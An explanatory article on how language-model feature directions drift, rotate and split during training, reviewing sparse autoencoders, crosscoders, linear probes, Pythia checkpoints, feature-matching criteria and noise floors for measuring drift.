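# How Feature Directions Drift, Rotate and Split During Neural Network Training

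## Features, their directions and training checkpoints

A neural network that processes language turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and many of the concepts it has learned seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, call these concepts features and the corresponding directions feature directions. Most of what they know about features comes from finished networks. But training takes many thousands of steps, each of which slightly changes the network's weights, and feature directions depend on those weights. During training, a direction can drift, the whole space can rotate, and a feature can split into several. Researchers track these changes by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

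### Activations and the residual stream

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a given text are its activations. Training adjusts only the weights, but this changes the activations for the same text.

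*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token. The stream starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. Most studies of drifting features take their activations from this stream, at one layer or a few.

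Layers interact with the stream only through matrices, so its coordinates are in principle arbitrary. Someone could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Two checkpoints might therefore differ only by a rotation, and every feature would then appear to have moved even though the network's computation was unchanged. Procrustes alignment, which finds the best-fitting rotation between two sets of activations, helps to distinguish this case from others. In practice, the coordinates are not entirely arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates carry special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

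### Features as directions, and superposition

The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of evidence behind it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

$$x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

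Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. In the classic example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". A feature can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, because the hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, to be linear.

A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions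 and dropped the other three. It represented more than two, in overlapping directions, when the features were usually inactive.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. Sparse features seldom occur together, which keeps the interference small, and a nonlinear step can filter out the rest. In these experiments that step was a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the same toy networks never showed superposition, however sparse the features were.

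### Measuring the angle between two directions

The standard measure of how far a direction has moved is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees.

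A cosine that seems low in two or three dimensions can be far above chance in a space with many more. The cosine between random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,024 dimensions that is 1/32, so two unrelated directions typically have an absolute cosine near 0.03. If a feature's directions at two checkpoints have a cosine of 0.5, that is sixteen standard deviations above chance, so the two directions are certainly related. But the feature's direction has also rotated by 60 degrees, and a detector still pointing along the old direction would register only half of the feature's strength. One author could correctly call this "significant drift" and another "notable similarity".

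### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually find a model's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. The layer they studied had 512 neurons, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features.

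An SAE works in two stages. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $e_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix, $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature strength,

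$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active on each input. Some variants drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ strongest features. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, for instance, keep 32. The decoder columns normally have length 1, so that $f_i$ carries all the information about strength and $d_i$ all the information about direction.

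Each feature has both an encoder row and a decoder column. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the columns as defining the features' directions and the rows as acting as detectors. A feature's detector can point in a different direction from the feature itself. For example, suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. If only B is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8), and a detector pointing along A's direction gives a false reading of 0.6. The detector (1, −0.75) avoids this error because it reads 0 when only B is active, and it still reads 1 when only A is active with strength 1. It is at an angle of about 37 degrees to A's direction.

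If B moves to (0, 1) while A stays put, the best detector for A becomes (1, 0). An encoder row can therefore change between checkpoints merely because a neighbouring feature has moved, which is a good reason to measure drift on decoder columns. Encoder and decoder vectors also differ substantially in real dictionaries. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights. From here on, "feature direction" means the decoder column.

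A decoder column is still an estimate, and good reconstruction does not guarantee that it is the right one. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for the linear case. Take a decoder $W$ whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and multiply it by any rotation $Q$ to get $W' = WQ$. Then

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

and both decoders reconstruct every input identically, though their individual columns point in different directions. Sparsity is what breaks the tie in an SAE, and it does so imperfectly: results vary from one SAE training run to the next. Bricken and colleagues themselves stayed agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also found that related features clump together, so the chance level of 0.03 is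 too lenient a baseline for telling a feature from its near relations.

### One code for several checkpoints

Separate SAEs trained on separate checkpoints produce separate dictionaries, and feature 17 in one has nothing to do with feature 17 in another. Researchers can match the entries afterwards, for example by comparing the inputs on which they fire, or they can avoid the problem with a crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced this kind of SAE to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to training checkpoints. For a text input $t$ and a checkpoint $c$, the reconstruction is

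$$\hat{x}^{\,c}(t) = b^{\,c} + \sum_i f_i(t)\, d_i^{\,c}$$

The strength $f_i(t)$ has no superscript $c$ because all checkpoints share it. The crosscoder multiplies each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's encoder matrix, computes a single strength from the sum, and uses it in every checkpoint's decoder. The direction $d_i^{\,c}$ can differ at each checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues counted a feature as the same if it activates on the same data, even if its direction changes. They called this change, which they studied across layers, "feature drift".

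Crosscoder columns need not have length 1. The sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its column, which pushes that length towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature contributes nothing. Ge and colleagues therefore use the length to measure how present a feature is, and treat its direction separately. Because each feature has one firing pattern for all checkpoints, a gradual change in what it responds to can appear only indirectly, for example as one feature fading while a similar one grows.

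### Linear probes

An SAE finds features without being told what to look for. A linear probe goes the other way: the researcher picks a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, labels a set of examples, and trains a classifier of the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b),$$

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ serves as the estimated probability that the property holds. The weight vector $w$ resembles an encoder row in that it is a detector, and it need not line up with the direction along which the model writes the property.

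*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* shows that if a rotation changes the activations from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$, a probe with weights $Q^{\top}a$ gives exactly the outputs that weights $a$ gave before. A probe retrained at each checkpoint can therefore score the same throughout while every direction in the space moves. Steady accuracy from retrained probes is evidence that the information is still present, but it doesn't show where. The rotation would affect only a probe that keeps its old weights when applied to the new activations.

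### The Pythia checkpoints

All of these methods need checkpoints, which few developers publish. The most heavily used set belongs to Pythia, a family of open language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released through the research group EleutherAI. The original release has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the random starting point, steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run covers about 300 billion. Step 1,000, a landmark in several of the studies below, is less than 1 percent of the way through training.

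Width, the number of dimensions in the residual stream, differs by size, and with it the cosine to expect from chance:

| Model | Layers | Width | Standard deviation of a random cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 0.044 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 0.036 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.031 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.022 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.016 |

When Pythia appeared, other model families offered few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest in each family. Pythia's models were also trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between sizes don't come from differences in training data. Other families now offer more checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) list roughly 1,450 for OLMo and 609 for Stanford's reproduction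 of GPT-2. They chose Pythia and the Stanford models partly because a standard interpretability library supports both, and partly because processing many checkpoints of a large model takes too much compute. Small models are more practical, and the experiments in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia models resolve ambiguous words, ran partly on a laptop.

Researchers also use small Pythia models partly out of habit, and *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) still compares its dictionaries on Pythia-160M. Most of the direct evidence on feature directions comes from models between 70 million and about 1 billion parameters, and much of it from the same few training runs. Exceptions include the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that Ge and colleagues used, and the OLMo and BLOOM models that *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied alongside Pythia-1B.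 When two papers on Pythia-160M agree, their agreement is good evidence that their methods work but weaker evidence about networks in general. Outsiders cannot easily check larger models, since Xu and colleagues found no public intermediate checkpoints for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

A researcher with a dictionary and a series of checkpoints can record two things about a feature at each checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues call them its function, meaning the pattern of inputs on which it fires, and its direction, meaning its decoder column. The definitions don't require the two to settle at the same time, or at all, so either could keep changing after the feature appears.

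## When a feature counts as the same at two checkpoints

Suppose a researcher finds one direction at step 10,000 and a different one at step 143,000. To conclude that a feature moved, the researcher needs a reason other than the directions themselves to think both represent the same feature. Without such a reason, the researcher can't rule out that the old feature disappeared and a new one appeared.

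Studies of training use four criteria to decide whether features at two checkpoints are the same. The features may fire on similar inputs, have similar decoder directions, have the same index in an SAE that inherited its weights from the previous checkpoint's SAE, or share a single activation strength in a crosscoder. These criteria can give different results for the same feature, and each can make a network look more changeable or more stable than it is.

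### Matching by firing pattern

Stecher and colleagues train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. They run the same 20,000 token positions through two neighbouring checkpoints and compute the correlation $r$ between the activation strengths of each feature at one checkpoint and each feature at the other. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A pair counts as one feature if $r$ is at least 0.5, and a feature without a partner counts as born or dead. This is the natural criterion for a study of drift because the matching ignores feature directions, so a feature can still be matched after its direction changes.

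The threshold is lenient, though. If a feature fires with strength 1 on some rare set of inputs, and a later feature fires with strength 1 on a fraction $p$ of that set and on nothing else, their correlation is approximately $\sqrt{p}$. A feature that has lost half its inputs still has a correlation of 0.71 with the earlier version, and it fails the test only after losing more than three quarters. Stecher and colleagues follow features through chains of matches, so losses can also accumulate. If a feature keeps 30 percent of its inputs at each of two transitions, the chain remains unbroken with only 9 percent of the original set left.

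Matching by correlation can also pair different features that occur together. If most semicolons in the sample come from computer code, a feature for semicolons and a feature for the ends of code statements will have similar firing patterns. If the two are paired, the angle between their directions will look like drift. Rare features are even harder to match, because a few firings give a poor estimate of a correlation. Stecher and colleagues leave out any feature that fires on fewer than 100 of the 20,000 positions (0.5 percent), which must exclude the features for most individual words.

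### Matching by direction

The alternative is to pair the features whose decoder columns have the highest cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this method to compare SAEs that started from different random weights. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

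That is a sensible test of whether two dictionaries agree, but it is circular as a measure of drift. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to about 46 degrees, so any feature that turns further than that goes unmatched, and the researcher records one death and one birth. The matched features have moved little because the matching selected them for it. If the whole space rotated so that every direction turned by 60 degrees, the researcher would conclude that the entire dictionary had been replaced. Lowering the threshold risks the opposite error of matching two different features, because related features have similar directions and the nearest column at the next checkpoint may belong to a neighbour.

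### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Whichever similarity measure a researcher uses, matching features between separate SAEs makes sense only if two SAEs trained on an unchanged network would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed, which determines the random starting weights, differed. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 percent. When they extended the Pythia experiment to nine seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

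If the two Pythia dictionaries had come from different checkpoints, someone matching features by direction would have reported that 58 percent of them disappeared between the checkpoints.

Many of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Agreement was better for features that fire often, for smaller dictionaries and for SAEs trained for longer. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different solutions.

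Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed single features across many more runs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and all on the same activations in the same order. For each feature in one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. This is a milder test than Paulo and Belrose's, since it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are smaller. The averages also hide a split: many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few lay in between. The type of SAE made a large difference:

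| SAE type | Features active per input | Explained variance | Reappear in at least 95% of runs | Reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the $k$ strongest features) | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
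| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features for a while, but it levelled off near 8 percent even with 10 billion tokens. Too little training therefore can't be the only cause, and Gerasimov and colleagues have a good candidate explanation. Although the unstable features don't reappear individually, together they span nearly the same low-dimensional subspace in every run. If several features lie in one plane, many different sets of axes describe that plane about equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the seed. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A feature of this kind may therefore seem to rotate between two checkpoints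 even if the plane hasn't moved.

The amount of SAE training data also affects how well features match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK variant on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 66.6 percent of the features in the 5-million SAE. But the average decoder cosine between partners was 0.454, and only 2.2 percent of features passed the 0.7 test on both sides. With 50 million vectors, agreement rose to 83.5 percent and the share passing the 0.7 test rose to 28.9 percent. Reconstruction at 50 million was already close to the reference, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well while its individual directions are still far from settled.

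Stecher and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or at most about 256,000 activation vectors. That is roughly a twentieth of the smallest amount in the Gemma experiment. The models and SAE types differ, so the percentages don't carry over, but directions from such short training are probably noisy. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds, the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 percent. But a count can replicate well even when the directions do not, so this check doesn't show how much of a low cosine between checkpoints is noise.

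### Inheriting the previous checkpoint's weights

Xu and colleagues avoid the matching problem by starting each SAE from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. They train the first on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 or 15 million. Feature 20,242 at one checkpoint then counts as the same feature as 20,242 at the next. They justify this with a theorem that activations change very little in a single training step if gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small. Saved checkpoints are usually a thousand steps apart or more, so they acknowledge that the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

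Because SAE training has many local optima, an SAE that starts from an old solution will tend to settle into a nearby one, and it may keep a column that an SAE trained from scratch would never find. Some evidence suggests that starting weights affect the result in this way. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching Gemma Scope features across layers depended on the shared seed.

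An index can also come to refer to a different feature. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of features from their 5-million and 500-million SAEs, and in two of the pairs both features have the same index. With so many features, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. Yet one of these two pairs, at index 2782, has an average similarity below 0.2. The feature at that index responds to the word "average" and nearby statistics in one SAE and to mathematical formatting in the other.

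Xu and colleagues see similar changes between checkpoints, which they call "shifting": an index that first represents one token later represents another token or a broader concept. They say strict tracking from the first checkpoint isn't feasible. In one of the Stanford GPT-2 models, nearly all activations briefly pointed the same way early in training, and tracking across that period became unstable.

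So inherited weights bias the measurement in both directions. Inertia makes drift look smaller than it is, while a shifted index adds movement that isn't drift. To check their results, Xu and colleagues ran the series backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern. This addresses the concern that early features had used up the dictionary's capacity, but not the concern about inertia, because the backward series also inherits its weights. The last SAE in the forward series also resembled a freshly trained one in loss, explained variance and sparsity, but the Gemma results show that SAEs can score similarly on such measures and still contain different features.

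### One shared strength in a crosscoder

All checkpoints in a crosscoder share each feature's strength, so a feature counts as the same at every checkpoint without any matching, but a change in its meaning shows up only indirectly. The strength also depends partly on the final checkpoint's activations, so a feature may distinguish two meanings of a word using information that only the final network has learned. A long decoder column at the early checkpoint then shows that the early activations correlate with the feature, but not that the early network could tell the two meanings apart.

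Crosscoders can also make a shared feature look as if it belonged to one model only. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which this happens. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for chat, but the mathematics is the same for two checkpoints. Both errors come from the sparsity penalty, which for feature $i$ is proportional to

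$$f_i\left(\lVert d_i^{\,1}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\,2}\rVert\right).$$

They call one error complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is strong in model 2 and weak in model 1, where its true column would have length $w$. Holding the strength $f$ fixed, the crosscoder chooses a length $\ell$ for model 1 that minimizes $f^2(w-\ell)^2 + \lambda f \ell$, and the solution is

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; w - \frac{\lambda}{2f}\right).$$

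If $w$ is smaller than $\lambda/2f$, the column has length zero, and the feature appears to be absent from a model that contains it. In a series of checkpoints, the feature would seem to form later than it did.

The other error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with different features for the two models. The penalty does not prevent this because it is the same either way. If the concept has strength 1 and columns of length 1, the penalty is $1 \times (1+1) = 2$ for one shared feature and $1 + 1 = 2$ for two separate features. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind, with one feature apparently exclusive to the base model and one to the chat model, whose directions had a cosine of 1. Across checkpoints, decoupling would look like one feature disappearing and another appearing, even though neither the meaning nor the direction had changed.

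To detect both errors, they ask how well a supposedly chat-only feature $j$ explains the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$. They find the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the part that it does reconstruct reveals decoupling.

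Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features showed one of the two errors. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features across a batch of inputs. This almost eliminated both errors, because no penalty pushes short columns to zero, and splitting a shared feature in two uses two places in the budget instead of one.

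The loss function Bayazit and colleagues give for their crosscoders contains the same penalty. In Pythia-1B, they found a feature for the word piece "man" that matters for grammatical agreement after 1 billion training tokens and again after 286 billion, but hardly at all after 4 billion. The network may really have stopped using the feature temporarily, but decoupling would produce the same pattern if other features covered its inputs at the 4-billion-token checkpoint.

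### A noise floor for drift

Two SAEs can learn different directions for the same feature even from identical activations, so a cosine below 1 between checkpoints is weak evidence of drift by itself. The noise floor is the cosine between the feature's directions in two SAEs trained at the same checkpoint with different seeds. A change between checkpoints counts as drift only if the cosine between them is below this floor.

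A simple model shows how to make the correction. Suppose an SAE's estimate $\hat{d}$ is the true direction $d$ plus an error $n$ of length 1, perpendicular to $d$:

$$\hat{d} = a\,d + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;n$$

In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. Two seeds at one checkpoint therefore have a cosine of about $a^2$, which is the floor $F$. For SAEs at checkpoints 1 and 2,

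$$\cos(\hat{d}_1,\hat{d}_2) \approx a_1 a_2 \cos(d_1,d_2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos(d_1,d_2) \approx \frac{\cos(\hat{d}_1,\hat{d}_2)}{\sqrt{F_1F_2}}.$$

Suppose the measured cosine is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. With floors of 0.8 and 0.9, the true cosine is about 0.71, so the feature has turned by only 45 degrees. With floors of 0.4 and 0.9, the true cosine is 1, so the feature has not turned.

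Floors that low may well occur at early checkpoints. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, they found almost no stable features. A network at step 1,000 presumably falls between a random network and a fully trained one. The similarity between a feature's current and final directions could therefore rise during training partly because SAEs get better at locating the feature, so each checkpoint needs its own floor.

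The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the control has to make this plausible. The SAEs for different checkpoints should have different seeds as well, or common starting weights will inflate their agreement. Researchers should also match features by the same criterion in both comparisons, because any matching rule favours some pairs over others. The correction fails for the features that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable, because the seed changes the choice of axes instead of adding a small error. Comparing whole subspaces is better in that case.

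When an SAE starts from the weights of an earlier checkpoint's SAE, a different control is needed. The earlier SAE can be trained further on its original checkpoint, for as many tokens as it would get on the next one. Any change in its feature directions then comes from the extra SAE training rather than from changes in the model. Training a new SAE from scratch on the later checkpoint shows which of the inherited features can be found without the inherited weights. For crosscoders, the equivalent control is to train several with different seeds on the same checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues used three seeds and found consistently good reconstruction, but this doesn't establish that the crosscoders learned the same directions.

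### The feature for "firm"

Feature 20,242 at layer 4, an example from Xu and colleagues, shows how far the four criteria can diverge. It responds to the word "firm". At step 0, three of the six strong activations they list are for companies, such as a landscape design firm, and three are for the sense of "solid" or "resolute", as in "absolutely firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, four are for companies and two are for the other sense, including one for a firm mattress. At the end of training, all six are for companies, most of them law firms. Xu and colleagues describe this as a feature with several meanings degrading to the most prominent one.

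Judged by its index, this is one feature that has narrowed. The narrowing describes only its strongest activations, so the feature might still fire weakly on mattresses.

When features are matched by firing pattern, the result depends on how often "firm" means a company. If it does in half of its occurrences, the correlation between the first and last patterns is about 0.71 and the feature counts as the same. If it does in less than a quarter, the old feature counts as having disappeared and the later one as new. In practice, Stecher and colleagues' rule would exclude the feature at the outset, because "firm" makes up far less than 0.5 percent of a text sample.

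The examples don't show the decoder directions, but the cosine between the step 0 and final directions seems likely to be low. At step 0, the activation for "firm" is essentially a random vector for the token, plus whatever the random layers add. The final direction has to separate "firm" meaning a company from "firm" describing a mattress. If the cosine is low, matching by direction would record the feature as replaced.

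A crosscoder might use a single feature with the same strength for every occurrence of "firm". If the final network writes the two senses along perpendicular directions of equal length, and the senses are equally common, the feature's best column for the final checkpoint is the average of the two directions, at 45 degrees to each. The feature would then appear to drift without changing meaning. Or the crosscoder might use two features, one for each sense, whose columns are nearly identical at step 0 and later separate. The narrowing would not be visible in either case.

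Drift, meaning a change in direction with the same firing pattern, certainly doesn't describe the whole history. Whether the feature split or narrowed depends on what happened to the sense it lost. Training a new SAE on the final checkpoint could settle this. If a different feature now fires on firm mattresses, the original feature split, and the index followed one of the parts. If no other feature does, the original narrowed.

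We can ask whether the feature drifts only after it has come to respond to companies alone and keeps doing so. To mark that point, we can use Xu and colleagues' definition of a "formed" feature, which counts a feature as formed from the checkpoint where it takes on the meaning it keeps until the end of training. They judge a feature's meaning by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Rotation across layers and changes in activity

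Researchers also use "drift" and "rotation" to describe how a feature's direction changes between the layers of a single trained network. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this for 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, in 29 models. For each concept, he used about 250 pairs of texts, one expressing the concept and one not. He defined the concept's direction at each layer as the difference between the average activations of the two groups. He then divided the layers into zones, each around a peak in how well the groups separate, and compared the directions at the start and end of each zone. The mean cosine was 0.285. Because the weights were fixed, this number doesn't measure change during training. A feature's direction could change sharply from layer to layer yet stay the same at layer 4 throughout training, or it could change little between layers but shift at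 layer 4 as training proceeds.

Henry's study is still a useful template for work on checkpoints because it includes a noise floor. He split the text pairs in half, estimated the direction separately from each half at the same layer, and found a mean cosine of 0.970 across seven models. In another model, Gemma 2 2B, it was only 0.760. The text pairs were labeled by concept, so he didn't have to match directions to each other. Henry points out that he measured the floor at the layer where the groups separate best, while the directions at the start of a zone are noisier, so the proper floor is probably lower. The headline figure of 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end, since longer zones leave more room for rotation. These problems are too small to explain the gap between 0.285 and 0.970, but they would be a serious concern in a study that found a cosine of 0.8.

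"Drift" can also mean a change in how often a feature fires along a fixed direction, as when someone applies one dictionary to a model before and after fine-tuning and compares the firing rates. A changed rate may mean that the model represents the concept more or less often. But if the model's direction for the concept has rotated, the dictionary's fixed direction will give weaker readings, and many will fall below the firing threshold. The feature will then seem to fire less often, even if the model uses the concept as much as before.

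## Evidence that directions move after meanings settle

Xu and colleagues, Stecher and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues all report that feature directions keep changing after the features' meanings have settled. They differ on how far the directions move and when, and part of each result comes from the method used.

### Reading a feature's meaning at each checkpoint

Xu and colleagues trained their main series of SAEs on layer 4 of Pythia-410M, using the first 33 checkpoints (up to step 22,000) and about every fifth one after that. Each SAE starts from the weights of the one before. They repeated the analysis at four deeper layers of the same model, in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and in the small and medium Stanford GPT-2 models.

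Token-level features fire mostly on one token, such as "century", while concept-level features fire on several related tokens. One concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and the function name "getRole()". In a sample of 256 features, some kept the same token throughout training, some changed from one meaning to another, and some began as noise and acquired a meaning later.

Xu and colleagues tracked each feature's direction by computing the cosine between its decoder column at each checkpoint and its final column. These similarities began low and widely spread, rose quickly, then levelled off at high values. They call these three phases initialization and warmup, emergent, and convergent, and they see meanings develop through similar phases. They also plotted the paths of randomly sampled columns and found that the columns still moved after their features had formed. They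 conclude that a feature's direction often keeps drifting after its meaning has stabilized.

This conclusion is based only on the plots. Xu and colleagues don't report how many degrees the formed features turn, or how many of them turn by a given amount. The plots are projections of paths through 1,024 dimensions, so distances in them may not match angles in the full space. A person also has to judge when each feature formed by reading its top examples, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. If a feature's strongest examples stay the same while its weaker ones change, the feature will be counted as formed too early.

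The definition of "formed" causes a larger problem. A feature that keeps the same token throughout training counts as formed from step 0. An untrained network already gives each token its own random vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "century" before the network has learned anything. All of that feature's movement, including the move away from its random starting point, then counts as drift after formation. This fits the definition of drift because the firing pattern stays the same, but the pattern came from the tokenizer. Drift in concept-level features would be more informative because the network has to learn their firing patterns, but the plotted paths don't separate these features from token-level ones.

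Xu and colleagues do have a measure that could date formation without hand labels. For each feature $i$, they take the inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint, typically 25 of them, and compare the network's activations for those inputs at checkpoint $t$:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\cos}\,(\text{pairs of top inputs}) - \overline{\cos}\,(\text{pairs of random inputs})$$

$M_i$ is high from the start for token-level features, while for concept-level features it starts low, climbs gradually and levels off. Because $M_i$ compares activations only within one checkpoint, a rotation of the space doesn't affect it. A researcher could treat the checkpoint where $M_i$ levels off as the point when a feature forms, and report the angle between the feature's direction there and its final direction. Xu and colleagues don't combine the two measurements this way, so their evidence suggests that formed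 features move but doesn't show how far.

In the series run backwards, inertia should keep the early columns close to the final ones, but they were dissimilar, as in the forward series. The large movement early in training is therefore probably real. Smaller movements late in training are less certain, because continued SAE training can shift columns by itself.

### Similarity to the final direction

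A feature's cosine similarity with its own final direction is 1 at the last checkpoint by definition, so a rising curve is weak evidence that the feature is stabilizing.

Suppose a direction never settles. Every 1,000 steps it turns by the same angle $\theta$, each time towards a new, unrelated direction. With $n$ such intervals left before the end of training, its cosine with the final direction is approximately

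$$\cos(d_t, d_{\text{final}}) \approx (\cos\theta)^n.$$

If $\theta$ is 8 degrees, and $\cos\theta$ is therefore about 0.99, the similarity is 0.24 at step 1,000, 0.37 at step 43,000, 0.61 at step 93,000 and 0.90 at step 133,000. The feature moves as fast at the end as at the beginning, even though the rising curve makes it look as if the feature is settling into a fixed direction.

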